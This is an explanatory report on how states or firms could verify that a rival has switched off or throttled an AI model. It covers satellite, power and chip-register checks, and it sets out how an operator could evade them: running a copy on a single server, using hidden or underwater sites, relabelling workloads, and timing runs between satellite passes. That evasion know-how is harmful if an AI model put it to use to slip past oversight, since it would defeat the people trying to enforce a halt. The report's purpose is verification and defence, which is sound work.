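# Verifying that a rival has switched off or throttled its AI systems

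## What counts as switching an AI system off, and what would have to be checked?

Verifying an AI halt means checking from outside that a state or company has kept a promise to stop running an AI system. Rivals need such checks when each would stop only if the other did. Some of the proposed methods come from arms control, which poses a similar problem. Most published work, however, concerns promises not to train new and larger systems. Checking that someone has stopped using an existing system is a different task, and it begins with deciding what "stopped" means.

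### Models, weights and the places they run

A model is the part of an AI system that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Models differ mostly in their weights, a file of up to trillions of numbers. Training is the long computation that produces the weights, and inference is the use of the finished model. Both run on specialized chips, chiefly graphics processors (GPUs), which companies install by the thousand in data centers, buildings that supply them with power and cooling. Most customers reach a model through a website or an API (application programming interface), a connection that lets their software send requests and receive answers, while the weights stay with the company. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model without the company's help.

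Model weights are easy to copy. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that the weights of the top open models, which developers publish for download, come to about one terabyte. A file of that size fits on a portable drive. Training also routinely leaves copies behind, because developers spread the weights over many chips and save snapshots along the way.

Suppose a rival, the operator, announces that it has stopped one model, M. Until then it served M to the public from three data centers of 100 megawatts each. At two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, they hold about 150,000 chips in total. The operator has reported all three to the other side, the verifier, which makes them declared sites. The sites also run other models, some training and ordinary cloud computing, none of which the operator has promised to stop or limit. M's API now returns an error message,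 and the verifier has to decide how far to trust the announcement.

### Five meanings of "off"

At minimum, the announcement could mean that the operator has withdrawn public access. A verifier can test this by checking whether M still answers queries from the public. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer after a US government order barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from accessing them (Siddiqui, 2026, *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI models*). An order about who may have access leaves a company free to keep the weights and let staff who aren't barred run them. European law has a similar limit. In *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, "withdrawal" means keeping a system in the supply chain off the market, and "recall" means getting it back from the organizations using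 it or disabling it there. Both terms concern copies on their way to customers or already with them.

A stronger reading is that M runs nowhere, meaning that no chip anywhere is producing output from M's weights or a modified version of them. Modified versions count because a lightly retrained M under a new name is still M for most purposes. Copies outside the developer's control count too, which makes this reading broader than the one in California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024) explains that the bill would have required developers to describe when they would carry out a "full shutdown". Its definition covered only those derivatives of a model that the developer controlled, so it excluded a copy held by a partner, a government ministry or a thief.

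The operator might instead stop all AI work at its declared sites. The verifier then checks whether any chip at three known addresses is training or running any model. This is a bigger sacrifice for the operator, but it is in one way easier to check because nobody has to distinguish M from other models. However, M could still be running at a fourth address. The five meanings are listed roughly from least to most demanding for the operator, but meeting a more demanding one does not always mean meeting the less demanding ones.

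A state can go further by cutting the power to its chips. Inspectors would then have to check that every chip on an agreed list is without power and that the list is complete. They can confirm the first by looking. Barnett says that, as a last resort, states that do not trust subtler monitoring could disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states see that they are off. These states would lose every benefit the chips were providing, including from uses nobody objected to. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes the same choice for governments, between shutting chips off and permitting workloads (the jobs that chips do) that someone has verified.

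Last, the operator could delete M's weights or lock them away, perhaps in a vault that both sides guard. Either step affects restart time, which is how long M would take to return to useful scale, so the claim concerns the future as well as the present. The verifier must establish that no usable copy exists outside the vault. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Even tamper-proof logs of the whole training process would not prove that no copy remains, since a developer with physical access to the hardware might extract the weights by measuring the chips' physical behavior.

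Nearly all of these are negative claims about every place M could be, which makes them harder to prove. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, while proving that it lacks one may take a large amount of evidence of various kinds. Likewise, someone verifying a halt can observe an error message or a dead chip, but not the absence of M from every other machine. According to Harack and colleagues, inspectors in other fields handle this problem by starting from declared sites, searching separately for omissions, and using the fact that key inputs are finite. If the operator owns 150,000 chips and can account for the work of 149,000, at most 1,000 are left to run M. This limit doesn't hold if the operator has secretly made or bought more chips.

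### Throttling

An operator might promise to cut back M without stopping it. Throttling takes several forms, and each turns into a claim about a ceiling.

| Form | What the operator promises | What the verifier must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | M gives at most a fixed number of answers a day | The total across all sites and users stays under the cap |
| Speed | M answers no faster than a set rate | Nobody, inside or outside, has a faster version |
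| Users | Only people on a list can use M | Nobody else gets answers, even through someone on the list |
| Capability | M runs with some functions off, or with less computing per answer | No unrestricted version runs anywhere |
| Rollback | An older model replaces M | The older model answers the public, and M runs nowhere |

Companies already restrict who can use their models. In September 2026 Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the general public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The model kept running for those who had access. Limits on computing per answer weaken a model more than they may seem to, because a model often does better when it reasons for longer or makes several attempts.

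Throttling is usually harder to verify than a halt. Any sign of AI work at a halted site is a violation, but the chips at a throttled site are supposed to be busy, so the verifier has to measure how much work they do and for whom. Rollback is the hardest of the five forms to verify because it requires showing that M runs nowhere while a closely related model runs legitimately on the same chips.

### Why stopped inference is harder to check than stopped training

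Large-scale training is hard to hide. Barnett estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but that the model can then run on a single cluster of a few. Proposals for international agreements reflect this difference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft US–China treaty that would ban training above a set amount of computation but allow inference on existing models to continue. To enforce the ban, the treaty would require monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. That threshold is very low for detecting training, but it could still be too high to catch someone secretly running a finished model.

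Training also needs fast links, because chips that train one model together must constantly exchange intermediate results. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose letting a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves while throttling the group's connection to everything else. This would make training across many groups impractical but still let text answers through, since they are tiny by comparison. Scher and Thiergart think the method is promising for verifying a limit on training. It would not work for a complete halt, because it is designed to let inference continue.

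Training a leading model takes months, so an inspector who visits unannounced once a month would find the run in progress. Inference is harder to catch this way because it can stop and start within minutes. If the operator secretly ran M for one hour in ten, an inspector making twelve visits at random times would have about a 28% chance (0.9 to the twelfth power) of finding M idle every time.

A mass service could still be checked, because answering millions of people takes a great many chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, designed their methods for inference as well as training, provided that the activity occupies thousands of high-end chips for months. They say that a small deployment could go undetected within the measurement error of power meters and similar sensors. How much that matters depends on what M can do on a few chips. Barnett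 worries most about models able to automate AI research, which could drive rapid progress through inference alone. But Barnett grants that a model that is dangerous only with a great deal of computing per answer may need clusters large enough for inspectors to be watching already. Nobody has settled how much computing current models would need to be dangerous.

Existing law gives a verifier little to build on. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the computing thresholds in the EU AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order and the emerging British rules, and found that they apply only to training, not to inference. Ansari then rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on inference. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but none was rated adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are largely one person's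 judgment. A second rater scored seven of the mechanisms, agreed exactly on five and was stricter on the other two, so Ansari's ratings may, if anything, be too generous.

### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's work between computing that the operator has declared and computing that it has not. For the three data centers, this means four checks. First, the operator's reports must be accurate. If a log shows that certain chips ran a translation model last Tuesday, they must have run it. Second, the reported work must be allowed, so the translation model cannot be M with a new label. Third, the reports must cover all the chip time at the three sites. Fourth, there must not be enough computing elsewhere to matter, whether in hidden buildings or in chips scattered in small lots.

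An operator who wants to cheat will choose whichever of the four is least likely to expose it, so the scheme is roughly as good as its weakest check. Suppose the verifier would catch 95% of attempts to run M at the declared sites but only 30% of attempts to run it at a hidden site. The operator would then use a hidden site, and the scheme's actual detection rate would be 30%. Baker and colleagues add that this rule of thumb may not hold for small violations spread over several checks.

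Many technical proposals do not cover the search for hidden computing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a way to record the data going in and out of a declared cluster, but excludes undeclared computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers tracking chips, but only specialized AI accelerators, and leaves consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors to later research. That omission may be tolerable for a ban on giant training runs, but it is more serious for a halt to a finished model, because running a model takes fewer chips than a giant training run.

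The 95% and 30% above are detection rates, the share of real violations that a check catches. Every check also has a false-alarm rate, the share of honest behavior that it wrongly flags. A detection rate means little without it, because a meter that raised the alarm every day would catch every violation. Suppose a meter wrongly flags 1% of honest readings, and the verifier takes one reading a week at each of the three sites, or 156 a year. If the errors are independent, an entirely honest operator has a 79% chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year. The verifier can demand stronger evidence before it reacts, but it will then tend to miss small violations, such as a secret remnant of M.

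### What a state can check and what a firm can check

States have more ways to look, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues list supply-chain tracking, intelligence gathering, monitoring of power consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand entry to a site they suspect. Harack and colleagues divide such methods into unilateral ones, which need no help from the operator, and cooperative ones, which do. Satellites and spies can reveal roughly what a rival has built but seldom what its chips are computing, and Harack and colleagues conclude that unilateral methods alone cannot reliably verify rules on AI. In the invented case, a capable state could probably find the three data centers and estimate how many chips they hold. To learn whether M is among the models still running there, it would need the operator to let in an inspector, a sensor or a piece of software.

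A firm has much less to work with than a state. It can query the rival's API, buy commercial satellite images and read the trade press, but anything more depends on what the rival agrees to in a contract. It cannot demand entry to a building. Cooperation is also harder to get. Harack (2026) observes in *AI Verification* that states hold back information for fear of exposing weak points in their industry or military, while companies fear that competitors will learn the insights behind their advantage. A company therefore has strong reason to refuse an inspector from a rival firm, and a firm that wants to see inside will usually have to send an auditor, a cloud provider or its own government instead.

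## How could a rival pretend to have stopped?

An operator that wanted to keep M after announcing a halt could run it on far fewer chips, move it to machines the verifier doesn't know about, or leave it at a declared site under another name. Using fewer chips makes the other two methods easier, because a small deployment is easier to move and disguise. How well an operator could hide M therefore depends heavily on how small the deployment can get. Anyone can work out that minimum size for at least one powerful model.

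### Shrinking the deployment

The developers of the leading closed models do not publish the models' sizes, so the calculation has to use an open model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). It has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), according to its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. On some tasks it performs almost as well as the best closed models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

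The minimum number of chips depends on their memory, because together they have to hold the whole model to run it at a useful speed. At two bytes per parameter, a common precision, 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 5.6 terabytes. At half a byte (4 bits), they would fill 1.4 terabytes. Moonshot publishes a 4-bit version, and the cloud company Spheron puts the file at 1.56 terabytes. The file is larger than 1.4 terabytes partly because some parts of the model stay at higher precision.

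NVIDIA (2025) lists 2.1 terabytes of GPU memory for its DGX B300, a server with eight GPUs. One server can therefore hold K3.1 Pro, with about half a terabyte left for requests in progress. Spheron has run K3.1 Pro on one eight-GPU B300 server, although vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models, describes the model's same-sized predecessor as barely fitting. Older chips hold less, so more are needed. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, the guide to a similar program, lists 32 H100s or 32 of Huawei's Ascend A3 cards. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, but someone hiding a copy can ignore that advice.

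The server draws about 15 kilowatts according to NVIDIA, or 16 using the two kilowatts per chip (including cooling) assumed for the three data centers. That is about as much power as 15 American homes use.

How much text this would produce depends on the work. Openzeka (2026), a distributor of NVIDIA hardware, ran K3 on one DGX B300 server, sending it 64 requests at a time, and measured 1,759 to 1,863 tokens per second, or 152 to 161 million a day. A token is a word or part of one, and the prompts and answers were very short, at 128 tokens each. Lambda, a cloud company, used prompts of 8,192 tokens to imitate work on long documents, and got only 298 tokens per second from two servers of an earlier type, or 26 million a day. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives a much higher figure, 6,083 tokens per second for each chip, but that counts the text the model reads as well as the text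 it writes. Openzeka estimates that one server could give 427 people short chat answers at an acceptable speed. That would be enough for a research group or a government office, but not for a public service.

A 100-megawatt site holds about 50,000 chips, enough for 6,250 such servers, so one copy would take 0.016% of the site's capacity. A 1% error in the whole site's power meter would be one megawatt, enough to run 62 copies. If a country had a million chips of this type, to take a round number for illustration, the eight chips would be 0.0008% of its stock. M may be bigger than K3.1 Pro. With ten times as many parameters at the same precision, it would need about ten servers and 160 kilowatts, or 0.16% of the site's capacity.

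An operator could shrink M by giving up some of its ability. K3.1 Pro's 4-bit weights are already compressed, and Moonshot trained K3 to work with them, which Openzeka says kept the loss of accuracy low. An operator whose M still uses 16-bit weights could do the same and cut the memory M needs to roughly a quarter. Rounding a finished model's weights without such training usually loses more accuracy, and the loss tends to grow quickly below four bits.

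The other method is distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model usually keeps the larger one's style and much of its skill at common tasks, but does worse on obscure facts and on long, difficult problems. The company Inferact trained a small model to predict K3's next seven tokens at a time, to speed K3 up. vLLM reports that K3 accepts about 4.7 tokens per step in coding but only 2.6 in creative writing. These figures measure agreement with K3 rather than ability, and they probably overstate how closely a stand-alone copy would match K3, because the small model can draw on K3's internal states.

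The full K3.1 Pro fits in one server, so its owner would have little reason to accept such losses except to get under a legal size limit. A rule worded to ban running M "or a modified version" also might not cover a distilled model, because it contains none of M's weights.

### Moving it elsewhere

K3.1 Pro's file would take about 21 minutes to send at ten gigabits per second, an unremarkable speed for a data center. The operator can send a copy elsewhere long before it announces a halt, so a verifier who starts watching on the day of the halt may already be too late. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the only chance to monitor inference may be to confine a model's weights to a few buildings from training onward, with security that the other side can check and that holds against insiders. They expect protection against the most capable states to take many years to build. Both work at the Machine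 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI. MIRI's *Summary* of their paper likewise presents securing the weights in a small number of data centers as the way to monitor every copy of a model. It is too late to do this for K3.1 Pro, because anyone can download it.

The copy then needs chips, and the simplest way to get them is to rent them abroad. SemiAnalysis lists prices of $2.26 to $3.00 an hour for a B300, so eight of them would cost between $160,000 and $210,000 for a year of continuous use. That is a trivial expense for any state and for most AI companies. But the operator risks exposure by putting its most valuable file on a machine that someone else controls, in a country whose government might inspect it. The provider would also have records of the customer and the payment, although a shell company could obscure both.

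A rival could use smuggled chips to run AI systems without renting from a cloud provider. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. At 32 H100s per copy, that is enough to run between about 3,100 and 31,000 copies of K3.1 Pro. This tenfold uncertainty makes verification harder, because a verifier would have to account for nearly every one of these chips to rule out covert inference.

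*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) pairs each way of detecting AI from outside a country with a way to evade it. Customs data can miss older chips and chips made domestically. Satellites can miss a data center that is underground or that releases its heat into a large body of water. The paper covers illegal training and illegal data centers, but the same evasion methods should work better for inference because there is less to hide.

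*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could secretly train a model on the seabed with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. It assumes 150 to 200 megawatts of power and 75 to 100 sealed pods, spread over two to nine hectares at a depth of about 35 meters.

Heat would probably not reveal the pods. Teague and colleagues estimate the warming by dividing the heat by the amount of water that flows past. A cluster 100 meters wide that releases 200 megawatts would warm the water by about 0.3°C, assuming the heat mixes to a depth of ten meters and the current flows at 0.17 meters per second. Sea-surface temperatures vary naturally by at least that much, and coastal currents are usually faster, which would reduce the warming. In the still water of a lake, they estimate that 150 megawatts could raise the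 temperature by 0.7 to 2.4°C. Satellite sensors also limit detection, since Landsat's thermal images have a resolution of 100 meters, and a newer commercial satellite records much finer detail but in a band unsuited to measuring absolute sea temperature.

Sound carries further, and Teague and colleagues think a listening device could pick up the hum of the whole cluster's transformers from roughly 5 to 20 kilometers away. The device would usually have to be inside the other state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the power supply, so at 100 or 120 hertz, but this is weak evidence of a cluster because ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same noise. Confirming the source would probably take an underwater vehicle with sonar.

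The best time to catch such a project is during construction or repairs. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the necessary power cables. Satellites can track these ships. Repairs would bring ships back, and they could be needed often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and people do much of the maintenance in such clusters by hand.

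These results apply only partly to a secret remnant of M. Copies of a model run independently, unlike the chips in a training run, so a failed server can go unrepaired without stopping the rest. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft kept a sealed capsule of 864 servers on the seabed off Scotland, and fewer than 1% failed. The capsule drew 240 kilowatts, enough for 15 copies of K3.1 Pro, though it held no GPUs. By the same formula, the capsule would warm the passing water by a few thousandths of a degree. A single pod would also be about 20 decibels quieter than the full cluster, which by the study's simplest formula would reduce the range at which it could be heard to three kilometers at most.

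A handful of servers would fit in a basement, so there is little reason to hide them on the seabed. Even for the giant training run, Teague and colleagues think underground sites and ordinary-looking industrial buildings would be easier to use than the seabed. Trucks can deliver the equipment to an industrial building in ordinary shipments, and people going in and out don't look suspicious.

### Calling it something else

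An operator that has no hidden chips, or doesn't want to risk using them, can keep M at a declared site and misreport what the chips there are doing. The most convenient cover is a closely related model. K3.1 Pro, for example, is K3 with further training, and the two files are the same size. If Moonshot promised to roll back to K3, a verifier who checked only the file size and the number of chips couldn't tell whether it had. Yet on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, K3.1 Pro scores 61.2% and K3 scores 56.0%. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that Moonshot replaced some of K3's layers with others that handle long texts more efficiently. That change might show up in detailed measurements.

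Scher and Thiergart doubt that power draw and similar outside measurements can reliably distinguish one kind of work from another when a state is trying to fool the verifier. Researchers have begun to test this with power meters. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful if the verifier is allowed to see the code for a time and learn what honest work looks like. The verifier can also rerun a sample of the declared jobs on computers both sides trust and compare the results.

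An operator could also falsely list working chips as broken or in transit between sites. Scher and colleagues address the first case in their draft treaty by counting a broken chip as working until inspectors have certified its destruction. They also propose paying for broken chips so that nobody secretly repairs them.

Finally, a rival could mislabel the building. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80% of the electricity data centers used in 2024 went to work other than AI, so a few AI servers could sit in an ordinary data center without changing its appearance. Scher and colleagues suggest also inspecting aluminum smelters, which use as much power as a large AI site, to make sure that nobody has converted one into a data center. "Military" may be the most useful label, because it gives the operator a respectable reason to keep inspectors out. The draft treaty would allow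 less physical access at sensitive facilities in exchange for more automated monitoring.

### Counting chips from the factory on

All of these tricks require chips. Chips are harder to make than buildings, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart want verifiers to track chips first and data centers second. Their main reason is that a state could probably hide a site with 5,000 H100s. Such a site would draw about six megawatts, and when they wrote, some 500 data centers already had more than ten. The US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more. Power use is also becoming a weaker clue, because the work chips can do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. Scher and Thiergart were worried about states splitting a training run among many such sites. Copies of a finished model can run at separate sites with no links between them, so the argument for tracking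 chips is stronger for a halt than for the training limit they had in mind.

They also point out that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. Inspectors enforcing a rule about data centers would enter hundreds of buildings with no AI in them, including some that run classified government networks. The chip supply chain is also narrow, and fewer than 20 factories can make the processors. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced ones, a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest features, and two or three companies dominate the special memory they need. China's growing chip industry is the main exception.

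Inspectors could begin counting chips with existing technology by visiting each site, comparing the chips with the owner's list and installing cameras to show that none leave. Later chips might reveal their rough location by how quickly they answer signals from servers in known places, but an owner who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the answers.

Scher and colleagues have drafted treaty language for this. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities and hand over a register of locations, chip types, quantities, connections and any serial numbers, which it would update at least every 90 days. It would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval from a joint technical body before moving any chips. Large data centers could stay where they are, but owners of clusters below 1,000 chips would generally have to move them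 to a monitored building and use them remotely. New chips would be monitored from fabrication to installation, and any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop making them.

A register of chips is as useful for enforcing a halt as for limiting training. One clause applies directly to a halt because it requires owners to switch off chips if inspectors cannot tell whether they are doing forbidden work. Inspectors then keep checking that those chips stay off.

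How much the register would help depends on the size of the cluster. The table combines Scher and colleagues' timetable and judgments with the figures above, using 1.2 kilowatts per H100 and 32 H100s per copy of K3.1 Pro.

| H100s in the cluster | Power | Copies of K3.1 Pro | Registered by | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 120 MW | 3,125 | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 12 MW | 312 | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
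| 1,000 | 1.2 MW | 31 | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 120 kW | 3 | Day 100 | May be quite difficult |
| 16 | 19 kW | 0 | Year 2 | Challenging |

A hidden copy of K3.1 Pro needs only the kind of cluster in the last two rows. Such a cluster would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s, but not by much. Thirty-two H100s are twice the limit, and a DGX B300 equals about 18 H100s by its speed at 8-bit arithmetic. A somewhat smaller model would fit under the limit. Scher and colleagues concede that the limit might have to fall to eight, and that someone could assemble an illegal cluster from loose chips that nobody had to register. The treaty text also gives countries 120 days to gather every cluster above the limit, but the plan for carrying it out allows two years for those under 100 chips.

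The other big gap is the chips that buyers already have. Scher and colleagues would trace them through several years of sales records, backed by interviews, informants and raids on smugglers. But much of this work falls to each country's own police and regulators, and the country itself may be cheating. Scher and colleagues admit that the register may not be enough if a government deliberately undermines its own search, so they also rely on spying and challenge inspections. Tracking chips through software updates would not help much, because an owner can decline the update.

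Even an honest count would have to be nearly perfect to rule out hidden copies. In a country with a million B300s, a register that was 99.9% complete would miss 1,000 chips, enough for 125 copies of K3.1 Pro and, at Openzeka's rates, about 19 billion tokens a day. A register would still limit the scale of cheating. The verifier could be fairly confident that M was no longer serving millions of people or running at the scale of a whole data center, and an operator that needed more than the unregistered chips would have to use ones that inspectors can visit.

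The ceiling should also fall over time. AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, so the unregistered stock will shrink if no new chips leak out of the factories. But an operator that has a few thousand hidden H100s and needs only 32 at a time has plenty of spares, so it may be able to keep running for longer.

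## Can satellites and grid data show that a data center has stopped?

Serving M to the public took up much of three 100-megawatt sites, and buildings of that size are hard to hide, although satellites can't find a few servers in a basement. A verifier looking from outside wants to know whether a building is a data center, how much computing it can hold, and whether it is working now. Researchers can answer the first two questions for many large sites, but verifying a halt depends on the third, for which there is much less evidence.

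### Finding and sizing a data center

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group finds and measures sites for its public catalog of AI data centers. Its analysts look for three features that warehouses and factories rarely combine: cooling units on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They usually start with a tip. For example, after reading that Amazon had sites in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings they found with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

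The cooling units also reveal the site's size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Analysts identify the type of cooling and count the units. They then estimate what each unit can remove from features such as the number and diameter of its fans, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. The last step is a formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

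IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw. Dividing by overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling units also have to remove. To get the peak power of the whole site, Epoch AI usually multiplies IT power by 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for others.

At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow stated in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure. Epoch AI expects 80% of such estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a much bigger error. When analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that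 size.

With an uncertainty of a factor of 1.4 either way, the estimate for one of M's three sites would range from 71 to 140 megawatts, or about 36,000 to 70,000 chips. An estimate that precise would expose an operator who declared a tenth of its real capacity.

In November 2025 the catalog covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Even at the top of that range, about a fifth of the world's AI computing is at sites outside the catalog. Most of the catalog's sites are in the United States, and many data centers under 100 megawatts are missing, so much of this gap may be unrelated to secrecy. Some designs are also hard to measure from above. Amazon's standard building, for example, can hold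 tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside.

Small sites are harder to recognize as data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings from satellite images. The program recognized every data center above ten megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about five to ten megawatts, and a one-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket.

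Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that it is difficult to determine the number of chips in a data center, their type or their power consumption from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cites their view and agrees that satellites cannot see chips indoors, but argues that images can verify construction and give a broad estimate of capacity. One of its two case studies is Colossus, a data center in Memphis that belongs to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Estimates based on the cooling equipment there ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

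Heim and Pilz's objection still applies to chips. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from what a company was buying when the site opened, then divides the site's power by the power each chip needs. The images supply only part of the data for that calculation. The result also measures capacity, not use. Cooling towers stay on the roof after the chips are switched off, so counting them the day after a genuine halt would produce the same estimate.

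### Signs that a site is running

Ordinary satellite photographs are best at exposing false claims about construction. The federation's other case study is a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows that parts of the foundations were still missing, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. A finished data center changes little on the outside. The federation concludes that such images are poorly suited to monitoring a working site, where parked cars may be the main sign of activity.

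Epoch AI has got somewhat further at Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of IT power and computing equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Its capacity is 7% that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer site in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The analysts looked for colored fringes on the cooling-tower fans to decide which buildings were running. Many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so a turning blade appears in a different place in each color.

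They concluded, partly from the fringes, that Building 1 was operating in June 2025. In March 2026 they saw water vapor above some of Building 1's towers but none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it. They concluded that Building 4 was not yet running at full capacity. By May, Building 4's fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

Such signs are much better at proving that a site is running than that it has stopped. Vapor condenses readily in cold air but often not at all in summer, so the lack of a visible plume above the towers in July would be weak evidence that the site had stopped. On a cool day a working site may need only some of its fans. The federation also notes that images don't reveal how fast a fan is turning, so they can't show whether a building is working at 30% or 90% of its capacity. Epoch AI lists no observation of Building 1 between June 2025 and March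 2026, so if Huawei had shut the building down in September and restarted it in January, the timeline wouldn't show it.

More frequent images would help, and a state could afford them. The federation says a recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $1,000 per image, photographing all three of M's sites daily would cost about $1.1 million a year, although clouds would spoil many of the images.

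### Heat seen from space

A thermal infrared camera records the heat that surfaces give off, so it works at night and can show whether a chiller is warm or cold. Landsat's thermal images are free, but their 100-meter pixels are too coarse for this. SatVu, a British company, sells thermal images with 3.5-meter pixels.

SatVu (2025) published a thermal satellite image of a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas. Like AI data centers, bitcoin mines run dense racks of chips around the clock. The company says that heat from the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the site are active and which are dormant. Someone verifying a halt would need nearly the same information. But SatVu was promoting its own product, and its release doesn't compare the image with the site's actual power use, so it can't be used to calculate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. SatVu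 also called the view near-real-time, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that the image most likely dates from 2023, before the company's first satellite failed.

Its replacement, HotSat-2, has done better on speed. It photographed activity at a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced the plant's first products from domestic crude, according to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026). SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reports that the satellite entered commercial service in June 2026. HotSat-3 has since returned its first images, according to SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026).

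Two satellites in low orbit cannot watch a site continuously. SatVu says the rapid revisits needed for fast-changing sites will come from a planned fleet of eight. Landsat's two current satellites together pass over a given place once every eight days, so if clouds hid the site half the time, a verifier would get a usable image about every 16 days. Because satellites follow predictable orbits, an operator could run M between passes and pause it before each one. This would be harder with a whole data center than with a few racks, because a large cooling system takes time to lose its heat.

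Weather and cooling design make thermal images harder to interpret, even on a clear day. Sunshine warms a roof whether or not anything is running beneath it, so night images are usually easier to interpret. Wind cools hot surfaces. A dry chiller blows out hot air, while an evaporative tower releases much of its heat as water vapor and can look cooler for the same load. Because moving air or water carries most of the heat away, analysts can't easily convert a surface temperature into megawatts of power use.

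Repeated images can avoid some of these problems. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data center in use may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips constantly run and need cooling. An empty building should warm and cool with the weather. A verifier could look for this change in day and night images from before and after a halt, using nearby buildings whose use should not have changed as a comparison. This should work fairly well for a complete shutdown of a large site, but it would probably miss a small part of the site that was still running.

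### The gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Thermal images have already helped outsiders challenge an AI company's claim about its own equipment. When xAI opened its Colossus data center in 2024, it brought in gas turbines to power the site. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit legal group, commissioned a flight over the site and counted 35 turbines. The mayor of Memphis replied that, according to xAI, only 15 were operating. Ordinary photographs couldn't show how many were running, so the group flew over again days later with a thermal camera. Its article, *Resistance to Elon Musk's xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* (2025), reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off significant heat.

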